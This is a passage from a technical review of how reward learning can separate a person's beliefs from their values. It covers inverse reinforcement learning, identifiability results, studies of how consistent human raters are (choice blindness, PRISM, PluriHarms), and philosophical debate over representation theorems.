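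"The bridge collapses" and "the robot hits someone" are better features because we can check whether each event happened without knowing how much anyone minds it. A label such as "reckless" is harder to replace because it also depends on what the rater thinks the driver knew.

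## Inferring beliefs and rewards together from actions and ratings

Lang and Forré's learner works only if someone describes the rater's beliefs to it. A learner that could infer both the beliefs and the rewards from what people do would be more convenient. Researchers have mostly tried this with people's own actions, such as the routes they drive, rather than with their judgments of clips. Computer scientists call inferring a reward function from actions *inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists independently developed very similar methods, which they call *dynamic discrete choice*. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields.

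### What actions leave open

Watching someone for longer gives us a more precise estimate of their policy, but even knowing it exactly wouldn't be enough to work out their rewards and world model. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, a policy has $|S|(|A|-1)$ free numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to one. A reward for each state and action has $|S||A|$ unknowns, which is already more, and a world model adds another $|S||A|(|S|-1)$. For a person who can move left or right in the row of seven cells, we would have to work out 14 rewards and 84 transition probabilities from 7 numbers.

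The standard model in both fields assumes that people choose actions by the logistic rule. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Here $p$ is the person's world model, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V(s) = \log\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}$. Economists explain the randomness by temporary circumstances that only the person knows about, such as being tired, which make some actions slightly better or worse. $V(s)$ is then the value the person expects from state $s$ when they can choose after seeing these circumstances. If someone goes left from cell 2 in 88 per cent of cases, we learn that the total worth of going left is 2 higher than that of going right, but not how much of this difference comes from immediate reward and how much from what the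 person expects to happen afterwards.

One reward function fits any behaviour at all. Set

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

and suppose that $V$ is zero everywhere. Then $Q(s,a)$ equals $\log\pi(a \mid s)$, and the sum of $e^{Q}$ over the actions is the sum of their probabilities, which is 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so $V$ really is zero everywhere, and the logistic rule gives back the policy we started with. The person in cell 2 gets a reward of −0.13 for going left and −2.12 for going right. This works with any transition probabilities, because the formula multiplies them by zero.

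Rawat and Rust point out that this reward equals $r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)V(s') - V(s)$, which differs from the true reward by terms that depend on the person's expectations. This is potential shaping with the person's beliefs built in. If the person goes left because they wrongly think the row wraps around, the fitted reward makes going left good in itself, and an agent trained on it would copy the mistake.

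### Assuming that one of them is known

Even if we knew exactly what a person believed, their policy wouldn't determine their rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) presents Magnac and Thesmar's result that two reward functions lead to the same policy under the same beliefs exactly when they differ by potential shaping. The usual remedy is to assume that we know the reward for one action in each state. This leaves $|S|(|A|-1)$ unknown rewards, which is also the number of free parameters in the policy. In John Rust's well-known study of bus maintenance, the action with the known reward was replacing the engine, whose cost was part of the model.

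To see why this is enough, call the action with the known reward $a_s$ and suppose its reward is 0. The logistic rule implies that $\log\pi(a_s \mid s) = Q(s,a_s) - V(s)$, so

$$V(s) = \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a_s)\,V(s') - \log\pi(a_s \mid s).$$

This gives one equation and one unknown per state, and because $\gamma$ is less than 1, the equations have exactly one solution. Once we have $V$, the choice probabilities give $Q$ for every action, and subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state from $Q$ gives the reward.

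This calculation uses the transition probabilities $p$ twice. Economists usually get them by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which can be estimated from records of what happened. This may be reasonable for a maintenance manager who has seen hundreds of engines wear out, but not for Ruth and Carl. Suppose they drive past the old bridge themselves, and we know that each counts the detour as a harm of 1. We can tell from how often they take the detour that both expect a harm of 2 from the bridge. If we also assume that they know the true chance of a collapse, 0.05, we conclude that both count a collapse as a harm of 40. The true figures are 10 for Ruth and 100 for Carl. A robot that used our figure would take the detour for both of them, which is a mistake in Ruth's case.

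No one could detect the error from their driving. The model has as many unknown rewards as the policy has free parameters, so it can fit any behaviour perfectly, whether or not its assumptions are true.

The same concern applies to much larger systems. Rawat and Rust describe a 360-million-parameter model of route choice that Google Maps researchers fitted to 110 million trips, and that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. If a driver avoids a street because they wrongly think it is always jammed, a learner that assumes drivers' beliefs are correct will infer that the driver dislikes the street.

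The assumption does more harm the more the false beliefs change behaviour, so a badly wrong belief can do little damage if it rarely affects what the person does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) tested this with simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go astray. The difference between their policy and the one the learner expected predicted the error in the inferred rewards better than the error in their beliefs did.

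A person's false beliefs can even help a learner infer rewards, provided that the learner's model of the person includes those beliefs. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole with two different rewards beyond it. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger. An optimist heads for the larger reward despite the risk, so the learner can infer which one is larger.

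### Beliefs from a known reward

Researchers can also assume the rewards are known and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study in which Anderson and colleagues (2025) inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. The researchers could plausibly assume that the reward was 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it.

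This is not enough by itself. If a player has three directions to choose from, their policy gives two free numbers for each score, but their beliefs about winning the point involve three. So the researchers also had to restrict the form of the beliefs.

A simplified example shows how such a restriction helps. Suppose a tennis server thinks that each serve has the same chance of winning the point at every score, and that serving wide is slightly better than serving at the body. At 40–30, winning the point wins the game and losing it leads to deuce. At 30–40, winning the point leads to deuce and losing it loses the game. If the server thinks they have a 0.8 chance of winning the game from deuce, then winning the point rather than losing it adds 0.2 to their estimated chance of winning the game at 40–30, and 0.8 at 30–40. The wide serve's advantage is therefore four times as large at 30–40,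 and so are the log odds of the server choosing it. A server who thought they had an even chance from deuce would favour the wide serve equally at both scores. We can therefore infer the server's confidence by comparing their choices at the two scores.

If the player also enjoyed hitting spectacular serves, the method would wrongly infer from that pleasure a belief that such serves win points. Tennis is a good case because the rules define winning, and professionals have strong reasons to care about it. It is harder to find a reward we could assume when someone drives to work or looks after a child.

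### Attempts to learn both at once

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) try to estimate a person's beliefs and values together. Their model describes a person in a small town by how much they like each restaurant, which restaurants they think are open, how strongly they discount the future, whether they foresee their own temptations, and how randomly they act. It starts with a prior probability for each combination of these characteristics and uses Bayes' rule to update it from the person's movements.

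In one example, a person takes a long route to a vegetarian café, although a shorter one passes a doughnut shop. They may be avoiding temptation. But the long route also passes a noodle shop that is closed, so they may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The walk is good evidence that they like noodles if they thought the shop was open, and no evidence about noodles otherwise. The learner assigns a probability to each explanation.

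Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with people's. When participants wrote their own explanations of two walks, the three kinds of explanation that the model rated highest were also the three most common. In another test, the person on the map went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that they preferred the café, and 27 of the 50 participants (54 per cent) thought so too. This is weak support, since that result is hard to distinguish from an even split. The tests also measure whether the model agrees with human guesses, not whether either is right. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

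In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first watch a person do tasks with known rewards and look for the world model under which the person's actions would have been nearly optimal. They then use this model to infer what the person wants in new tasks.

For the first step to work, the person must have the same beliefs in every task and not change them with practice. There must also be several tasks, because if someone only ever steers towards one target, a world model in which every action leads straight to that target will explain whatever they do. The beliefs must also have few unknowns. The researchers used at most seven in tasks with continuous positions and speeds. They say that their method could in principle learn the beliefs without knowing the rewards, but that this usually proved too difficult.

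The method was tested on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as nine tasks with known goals. Players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity, and the game ran more slowly in the learned world model than in reality. An assistant then used this model to infer where the player meant each key press to take the spacecraft, and chose the action that would take it there in the real game. With the assistant, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

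The improvement suggests that the learned model captured something real about the players, but it may not have been a belief. Someone who understands the physics perfectly but reacts slowly will also play as though the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no independent measure of what the players believed. They tested the second step, learning rewards, only with simulated people in a grid world. There, learning the world model first gave accurate rewards, while assuming correct beliefs did not. Learning rewards and beliefs simultaneously did better than chance but much worse than learning the world model first.

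Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return to simultaneous estimation with a weaker form of rational expectations. Their learner looks for rewards and beliefs that maximise the average of

$$\log\hat\pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\log\hat p(s' \mid s,a)$$

over the recorded steps. The first term rewards it for predicting the person's actions, and the second for attributing beliefs to the person that predict what actually happened next. The larger $\lambda$ is, the more accurate the learner assumes the person's beliefs to be. Wei and colleagues explain that some such assumption is needed because a learner can't otherwise distinguish a truly high reward from an over-optimistic belief. They say that theirs reduces the problem only "to some extent". In their experiments with simulated robots, they measured how well the trained agent performed,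 which doesn't show whether the beliefs it attributed to the expert were right.

Beliefs and rewards can be inferred from a person's ratings of an agent's behaviour instead of the person's own actions. In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (2020), which Marklund and Van Roy cite, Ze Gong and Yu Zhang use ratings of a robot's trajectories to infer both a reward function and the rater's biased beliefs about how the robot works. Suppose a wheeled robot goes around a kerb and gets a low rating. The rater may dislike the place it went through, or may wrongly think that it could have climbed the kerb and saved time. A learner that assumes the rater's beliefs are correct has to choose the first explanation, while one that allows for biased beliefs can consider both. To tell which is right, it needs ratings of other routes and some restriction on how the rater's beliefs about one kerb relate to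 their beliefs about the next.

### When we don't know how people plan

All these methods assume that people act roughly in line with their beliefs and values. But people also procrastinate, forget and miscalculate. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens if we don't assume how people plan. Their *planner* is whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy, including the person's false beliefs and all their biases. The task is to split a known policy into a planner and a reward function.

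Any reward function will fit, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy. This is more general than the rescaling argument, which still described people as maximising expected utility. One might hope to rule out such strange explanations by preferring simple ones, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that this doesn't work. Suppose we know every move that a good but imperfect chess player would make in every position. At least five explanations fit:

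| What the player wants | How the player chooses moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Plans ahead, with some typical human errors |
| To lose | Plans in the same way, but treats every reward as a penalty |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule that gives a move for each position |
| To make exactly these moves | Picks the move with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly these moves | Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward |

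Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The simplest explanation that fits contains a planner and a reward function, and running the planner on the reward function gives the player's policy. A few more lines of code can turn this policy into a fixed rule and add a reward function that is zero everywhere. The result is the third explanation in the table, which is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest one. The same reasoning applies to the last two, so a preference for simplicity can't exclude any of them.

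Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than these three, because it has to specify exactly how large each of the player's biases is. It also depends on judgments about what counts as a mistake, which differ between cultures and even from one occasion to another. The sensible explanation may still be about as simple as the three, but their argument about the second explanation doesn't depend on the conjecture. Putting one minus sign in front of the reward and another in the planner turns a player who wants to win into one who wants to lose, so however simple the right explanation is, its opposite is almost as simple.

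The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a language designed for the purpose, a single character could stand for the right explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and their result covers only languages in which steps such as running a planner or reversing a sign take little code. This restriction seems fair, because we would already have to know the right explanation to design a language that favoured it.

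Observing the person in more situations won't help either, because the argument holds even if we know what they would do in every state. If we count speaking as an action, this includes what they would say about their goals. A player who says "I want to win" might want to lose and be wrong about that too.

If we assume that people sensibly pursue their goals, given what they believe, we exclude the player who wants nothing. But false beliefs can still reverse a reward, just as a perverse planner can. A driver who brakes at red lights may want to avoid crashes, or may want to crash and believe that braking causes crashes. To rule out the second explanation, we have to assume that the driver's beliefs are roughly right, or at least that they improve with experience.

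*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) shows how much we can infer from people whose choices improve over time. If we assume only that someone's average loss, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks towards zero, we can learn which actions are best for them by copying their latest choice in each state. But no method can reliably learn how much better these actions are. If the person's estimates of what each action is worth converge to the truth and they keep choosing by the logistic rule, we can also infer the size of these differences, up to a constant, from how often they choose each action.

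People can infer each other's goals, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about likely goals and reasonable behaviour that people couldn't have learned from observation alone. Their result shows that a learner needs some assumptions of this kind, but it doesn't show that such assumptions are wrong or hard to find.

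### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to find out how few assumptions would be enough. They trained a neural network to imitate the person's planner, so they didn't have to list the person's biases in advance. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that we know what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

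They tested this with simulated people in 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had rewards. Some overestimated how reliably their moves would work, some underestimated it, and others were short-sighted or gave in to temptation. Half of the simulated people also acted with some randomness. The researchers trained an agent on each inferred reward function and measured how much of the maximum possible true reward the agent got.

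| Learner | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumes noisy but unbiased planning | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learns planner and rewards together from an arbitrary start | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. This learner's rewards were almost useless, but not because it modelled the person's behaviour badly. When the researchers moved the walls and had it predict the actions of a perfect planner, it got 72 per cent right, compared with 64 per cent for the learner that started from an optimal planner.

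Learning people's biases also had a drawback, because the neural network planned imprecisely. When the simulated people planned perfectly, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98 per cent of the possible reward, while the network recovered about 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and they recommend combining data with what we already know about human biases.

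Their detailed results suggest that false beliefs were not the main difficulty in these tests. The exact algorithm assumed correct beliefs, yet it recovered 97.5 per cent of the reward from overconfident people and 98.9 per cent from underconfident ones when they didn't also act randomly. When overconfident people did act randomly, it recovered 8.7 per cent. A person with slightly wrong ideas about slipping still walks to the best square and stays there, which shows the learner where it is. Someone who thought the grid wrapped around could be much harder to learn from.

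### What clips add

Reddy and colleagues observe that a person's actions reflect the results they expected, which may not be the results they got. A Lunar Lander player who fires the engine too late may have underestimated gravity, or may not mind crashing. Seeing the crash doesn't help us decide which explanation is right, because the player chose the action before it happened. But we can find out whether the player minds crashing by asking them to choose between a clip of the crash and a clip of a safe landing.

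Rated clips also supply more numbers than actions do. In the row of seven cells, actions reveal only the policy's 7 numbers, however long we watch. Comparing the 28 possible two-step clips gives 27 differences in score, and longer clips give more. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return has to find 14 rewards and 7 value estimates, but not the 84 transition probabilities, because the value estimates stand in for them. Actions alone give too few numbers to determine the unknowns. Clips give enough, but that doesn't guarantee a unique solution, and potential shaping can still leave the unknowns undetermined if raters see only clips that could really occur.

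This benefit depends on raters responding to what happened. In the standard model, an action's advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, equals the logarithm of $\pi(a \mid s)$. A rater who scores clips by cumulative advantage therefore adds up the log probabilities with which they would have taken those actions themselves. If we already knew how they would act, we could predict all their comparisons and would learn nothing new about their values from them. Outcome bias, which Baron and Hershey found in people judging physicians' decisions, is a fault in that setting, but a rater who lets outcomes count gives a learner evidence that the rater's actions could not.

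Actions are still useful for finding out what people believe. If we already know from their clip ratings how bad Ruth and Carl each think a collapse would be, we can infer from the routes they drive how likely each thinks it is. The tennis study also infers beliefs from actions using a known reward, but here the reward comes from the clip ratings. This works only if each of them cares about the same things when rating clips as when driving.

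## Whether real raters have stable beliefs and values to recover

Every method so far assumes that a rater has values and beliefs and combines them to judge a clip. Simulated raters do this because researchers program them to. A person might follow a rule of thumb instead, or answer at random because the form requires an answer. An algorithm would still fit a reward function and value estimates to such answers, so we need separate evidence about how people judge.

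### Looking past the end of the clip

Knox and colleagues studied people's judgments with a game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, hitting a sheep costs 50, and most other moves cost one or two. The participants learned these amounts, practised driving, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers dropped "can't tell" answers and excluded people who did badly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 1,812 judgments from 50 people.

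For example, suppose the van starts five moves from its destination, and every move except the last costs a dollar. In one clip it drives three moves closer, and in another it drives three moves away. The partial return is −3 in both clips. But the van that drove closer can still earn 49 dollars and the other only 43, so driving closer has a regret of 0 and driving away a regret of 6.

Knox and colleagues found that, among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. This would not happen if people judged clips by partial return alone. The pattern held for both of the differences for which there was enough data (rank correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001).

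They also measured how well each score predicted answers they had not used to fit it. The table gives the average loss (lower is better) and the approximate probability that the model gave to people's actual answers, calculated from that loss.

| Prediction based on | Loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

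Regret predicts people's answers only slightly better than the other score, and neither predicts them well. This is partly because people could call two clips equally good, and no model of this kind can do better than chance on those answers. The researchers also designed the game so that the best play, which regret depends on, was hard to work out. A score based on people's own estimates might have done better.

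With about 180 or more answers, the rewards learned under either assumption always led to near-optimal driving. With 18 to 90, the regret assumption succeeded more often, even though the researchers had added pairs of clips specifically to help partial return. Without those pairs, the van trained under partial return did worse than one that moved at random.

So people take into account where a clip leaves the agent, but they may not be using a world model. Someone who likes clips that end near the destination would give similar answers without estimating any future reward. The researchers also gave the participants their values, in dollars, so the data can't show whether people have settled values of their own.

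### Expecting more or less of the agent

The regret score assumes that raters imagine the best possible play after each action. Dandekar and colleagues replace this with the play that the rater expects from the agent after training:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the policy the rater has in mind, and $A^{\pi_b}$ is the advantage of an action if the agent follows that policy afterwards. Their cliff-road example works this way, and they also give a simpler one. An agent can take a safe action worth 0, or move to a position where its own next decision will win or lose the game. Suppose a win is worth 10 and a loss −10. A rater who expects the agent to decide correctly nine times in ten values the risky position at 8, while a rater who expects four in ten values it at −2. The first rater will therefore prefer the risky position and the second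 the safe action, even though they want the same thing and know the same rules.

Their bound on the damage from such misjudgments is ten times the misjudgment at $\gamma = 0.9$. It covers the worst case, in which the agent is always in the state the rater misjudged. They also prove a version that multiplies each misjudgment by the share of time the agent spends in that state, with later steps counting less. If this share is 2 per cent, the bound for a misjudgment of 1 falls from 10 to 0.2.

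In their simulations with cliffs, larger mistakes about the agent's randomness weren't always more harmful. When the agent never acted at random, a rater that assumed 30 per cent randomness produced an average return of 1.71, but one that assumed 50 per cent produced 3.47. When 30 per cent of the agent's actions really were random, the correct belief produced the best return, but at −3.70 it was only slightly better than the −4.07 from assuming no randomness.

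The simulated raters followed the formula by design, so the evidence about people comes from the driving study. Participants who had seen the car crash favoured more cautious clips than those who had seen it drive well. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving on the same route. In one pair, the car overtook a slow driver in one clip and stayed behind in the other. Staying behind is sensible for a car that might swerve while overtaking, even if the clip shows it overtaking perfectly.

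The effect had a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Ignoring ties, this means a randomly chosen person who had seen the crash would be more cautious than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the videos made no difference. People who saw no video answered more like those who had seen good driving. They may have assumed the car was competent, but the study was too small to confirm this.

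The researchers recruited 259 people, and 113 of them failed the checks. To pass, participants had to strongly prefer normal driving to a crash and to running a red light. They also had to say they were extremely confident in those preferences. The results therefore describe attentive and confident people, and the effect could be larger or smaller among the raters a company would hire.

If a single video can change people's answers, a trainer needs to keep track of what raters have seen. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical runs of the current agent, and warn that showing only the good runs would manipulate them.

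### Explaining a choice one didn't make

The driving studies support the assumption that expectations affect judgments. Research on how people judge text, rather than an agent's behaviour, raises a more basic doubt about whether some answers express any settled belief or value.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses, 20 times each. After half of their choices, they were shown the chosen response again and had to explain why it was better. In four of these cases per person, the page instead showed the response they had rejected and presented it as their choice. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap *choice blindness*. Participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91 per cent; 95 per cent confidence interval 86 to 94), and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

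One participant, choosing between two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, picked the one that explained the connection with the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer *is* a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

Someone can have a good reason for picking one of two unfamiliar texts and forget a moment later which one it was, or notice the swap and not bother to object, so it doesn't follow that 91 per cent of preferences are meaningless. The swap also happened after the participants had chosen, and a trainer would normally record that choice without swapping anything.

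The explanations suggest that many people did have reasons. In 69 of the 200 cases, the explanation fitted the response the person had originally chosen, even though the screen showed the other one. In 42 cases it fitted the swapped response, in 71 it was too vague to tell, and in 18 the person noticed the swap. Language models did most of this sorting, and Wu checked the results by hand.

In the 42 cases, people gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, so asking raters to explain their answers may not reveal what they believe. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which swaps changed what people chose later, including how they intended to vote. This is a bigger problem for separating values from beliefs, because part of a preference can come from being told that one has it. Wu didn't test whether this happens with AI responses, or whether people would make the same choice twice.

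### Rating the same thing differently

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated the same thing more than once. They draw on two older ideas. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people who answered the same political questions months apart seemed to answer at random. A *non-attitude* is an answer like this, given by someone who has no opinion. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often *construct* a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. A constructed preference reflects something the person cares about, but a different wording might have brought out something else they care about.

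In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, the researchers found 44 cases where one person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes in doing the task and 1 as a real view that was still unsettled.

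These numbers come only from cases that were already inconsistent. PRISM has 683 pairs in which one person rated nearly identical content twice, and the two ratings differed by 15 points or more in 136 of them (20 per cent). Most repeated ratings were therefore fairly stable.

They also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. Three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words. People's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of cases, and more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent. One person gave 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another.

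Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a constructed preference that depended on the wording. But the request rated 0 asked for a plan to maximise the reactor's power, and the person may not have realised it was dangerous. In that case their values were stable, and the wording changed only their belief about what the request would lead to. We can't tell from two ratings which explanation is right.

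The more consistent half of the raters rated the requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. In an analysis with small groups of raters, which are typical of RLHF, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of requests.

This shows that it matters whose answers a trainer keeps, but it doesn't show which verdicts are right. On a scale that stops at 100, someone who rates almost everything near 100 can't be very inconsistent, so removing inconsistent raters may partly mean removing lenient ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't know whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

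The researchers argue that the inconsistency isn't just inattention, because it also occurs among people who pass attention checks and varies with the content and wording. They also found that demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of it, so a trainer couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting different people.

Consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for splitting a rater's judgments into values and beliefs. A rater who always mistakes a hovering robot hand for a grasp will pass every consistency test while holding a false belief. A rater who likes a fast drive but marks it down after seeing the same car crash will fail the test, though they have only changed a belief, and for a good reason.

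### What random answers do to the learned rewards

If some answers are random, one might expect them to cancel out. They do cancel out in one respect, because the better clip still wins more often. But they also distort the sizes of the differences. Suppose a fifth of all answers are coin tosses and the rest follow the logistic rule with probability $P$. The rater then chooses the better clip with probability

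$$P' = 0.1 + 0.8P.$$

A trajectory that leads by 2 in score is now preferred 80 per cent of the time instead of 88, and one that leads by 4 is preferred 89 per cent of the time instead of 98. A learner that doesn't account for the coin tosses will infer leads of 1.4 and 2.0. It will estimate that the larger lead is about 1.4 times the smaller one, when it is really twice as large. An agent that relies on these estimates could therefore make the wrong choice between risking a large but unlikely harm and accepting a small certain one.

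The learner can correct for this if it knows the share of random answers. For example, if people choose a safe arrival over a crash only 90 per cent of the time, about a fifth of their answers are probably random. But the share may be much higher for pairs that give people no reason to prefer either clip, so an estimate from obvious pairs may not apply to the rest.

To measure the effect of bad answers, Wu deliberately reversed some of the answers in a dataset and trained reward models on it. Reversing a random 10 per cent lowered the models' accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, a drop that a trainer could easily miss. Wu had to reverse about 16 per cent of answers for a small model, and 33 per cent for a larger one, to halve the average difference between the scores of better and worse responses.

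Reversing the 30 per cent of answers where the responses were closest in score erased almost everything the models had learned, while reversing the 30 per cent with the clearest differences did much less harm. People are probably least reliable about close pairs, but the experiment is harsher than real life because it reversed all of those answers, and someone guessing would still get half of them right.

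We don't know how much of this applies to clips. Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and a safe arrival is clearly better than a crash. Two clips of an untrained robot twitching on the floor may be more like the two greetings. A trainer could test this by showing raters some pairs twice, preferably close together so that their beliefs have little time to change.

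### Whether the numbers describe a mind

Even if a rater's answers are perfectly stable and some utility function and world model fit all of them, philosophers disagree about whether that utility function and world model describe something in the rater's mind or are only a convenient summary of the answers. The dispute concerns *representation theorems* such as Savage's, which prove that a probability function and a utility function can represent any preferences that meet certain conditions.

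Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that we can learn little about the mind from such a fit. They point out that we could represent a cash machine as a tireless bank clerk even though it isn't one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes, whose preferences satisfy all the axioms, the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still prefers to keep her safe. The representation theorem would assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, which would no longer match his beliefs and desires.

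Meacham and Weisberg reject the objection that such a mind is impossible because beliefs and desires are simply whatever guides our choices. They reply that this is a further assumption about psychology, and that the evidence is against it. Emotions such as fear can interfere with the effect of beliefs on choices. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would sooner leave the room than brush one off their desk. People will also drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, which is hard to explain by how much they value ten dollars.

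A more cautious defence is that people *approximately* maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg answer that other models of choice, such as prospect theory, are about as simple and predict people's choices better. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that these theorems don't show that the probabilities must match a person's degrees of belief. He would rather start with probabilities justified by how close they come to the truth, and use them to work out what people should prefer.

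If Meacham and Weisberg are right, a split is correct only if it matches what the rater actually believes and wants, and a split can fit the rater's judgments perfectly without doing so. In Armstrong and Mindermann's chess example, it would then be false to say that the player wants to lose, because the player actually wants to win. There may also be no correct split of the usual form. When Ruth prefers the detour to the bridge, we say that she multiplies a 0.2 chance of collapse by a harm of 10. If she just finds old bridges frightening, she never did this multiplication, and there is no probability or harm value to recover.

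In 2000, the philosopher Lyle Zynda drew a different conclusion from the fact that many descriptions fit the same preferences. Meacham and Weisberg illustrate the problem with a function that turns each probability $p$ below 1 into a new number:

$$b = \frac{1}{1-p} - 2.$$

Ruth's probability of 0.2 becomes −0.75. A negative number can't be a probability, but it can still describe her choices if we say that she weighs each harm by $1 - 1/(b+2)$ instead of by her degree of belief $b$. For −0.75 this weight is 0.2, so she still expects a harm of 2 from the bridge and makes the same choices.

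In Zynda's view, the two descriptions differ only in notation, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The only real features of Ruth's beliefs are the ones shared by every description that fits, such as her belief that a collapse is less likely than a safe crossing. On this view, a split is correct if it gets this order right, and it makes no sense to ask whether her degree of belief is really 0.2.

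Meacham and Weisberg object that this leaves out too much. We could no longer say that Ruth thinks a collapse *much* less likely than a safe crossing, or that she is more confident of a collapse than Carl is. Such differences seem to affect behavior. For example, most of us could decide at once whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but would need longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one.

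Correcting Ruth's mistake also takes more than a ranking of which events she thinks are more likely. To replace her belief about the bridge with the true chance of 0.05, an agent has to know that she counts a collapse as a harm of 10. It can work this out from her choices only if her 0.2 is meaningful as a number, not just as a place in the ranking. Even the ranking is reliable only if people prefer to bet on whatever they think is more likely. The husband who would enjoy money half as much after his wife's death thinks the operation has an even chance of success, but he would rather bet on success than on failure.

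Savage defined beliefs in terms of bets, which let him avoid the question of what is in the mind. If a rater's preferences satisfy his postulates, the split into values and beliefs is correct by definition. Meacham and Weisberg reply that real people often violate the postulates, so under this definition they would have no degrees of belief. The definition also doesn't settle the case of dollars and yen, where the same choices fit two sets of probabilities.

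Economists have a better defence of the preference-based view. Dekel and Lipman (2010), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, argue that descriptive economic theory aims for prediction and understanding, and they judge representation theorems by what they contribute to these aims. A theorem can contribute even if nobody has a utility function in their head. By this standard, a split is good if it predicts well. The cash machine is then no objection, because describing it as a tireless clerk lets us predict its behaviour quite accurately.

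Whether one split is more correct than another depends on what the split has to predict. If it only has to predict more choices between similar clips, every split that fits is equally good, and there is no fact about which one is correct. But if it also has to predict what Ruth and Carl would choose once they learned the bridge's true chance of collapsing, a split that gave Ruth's values to Carl would make a false prediction, because the two would then choose different routes.

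This seems the right standard for training agents, because the agent needs to know what the rater would choose if better informed. We don't have to decide whether Ruth's 0.2 is really in her mind. But the rater must have a fairly settled answer once informed. The person who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 may not have one, and telling them more about the greeting probably wouldn't help.

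## What goes wrong when a mistaken belief is learned as a value

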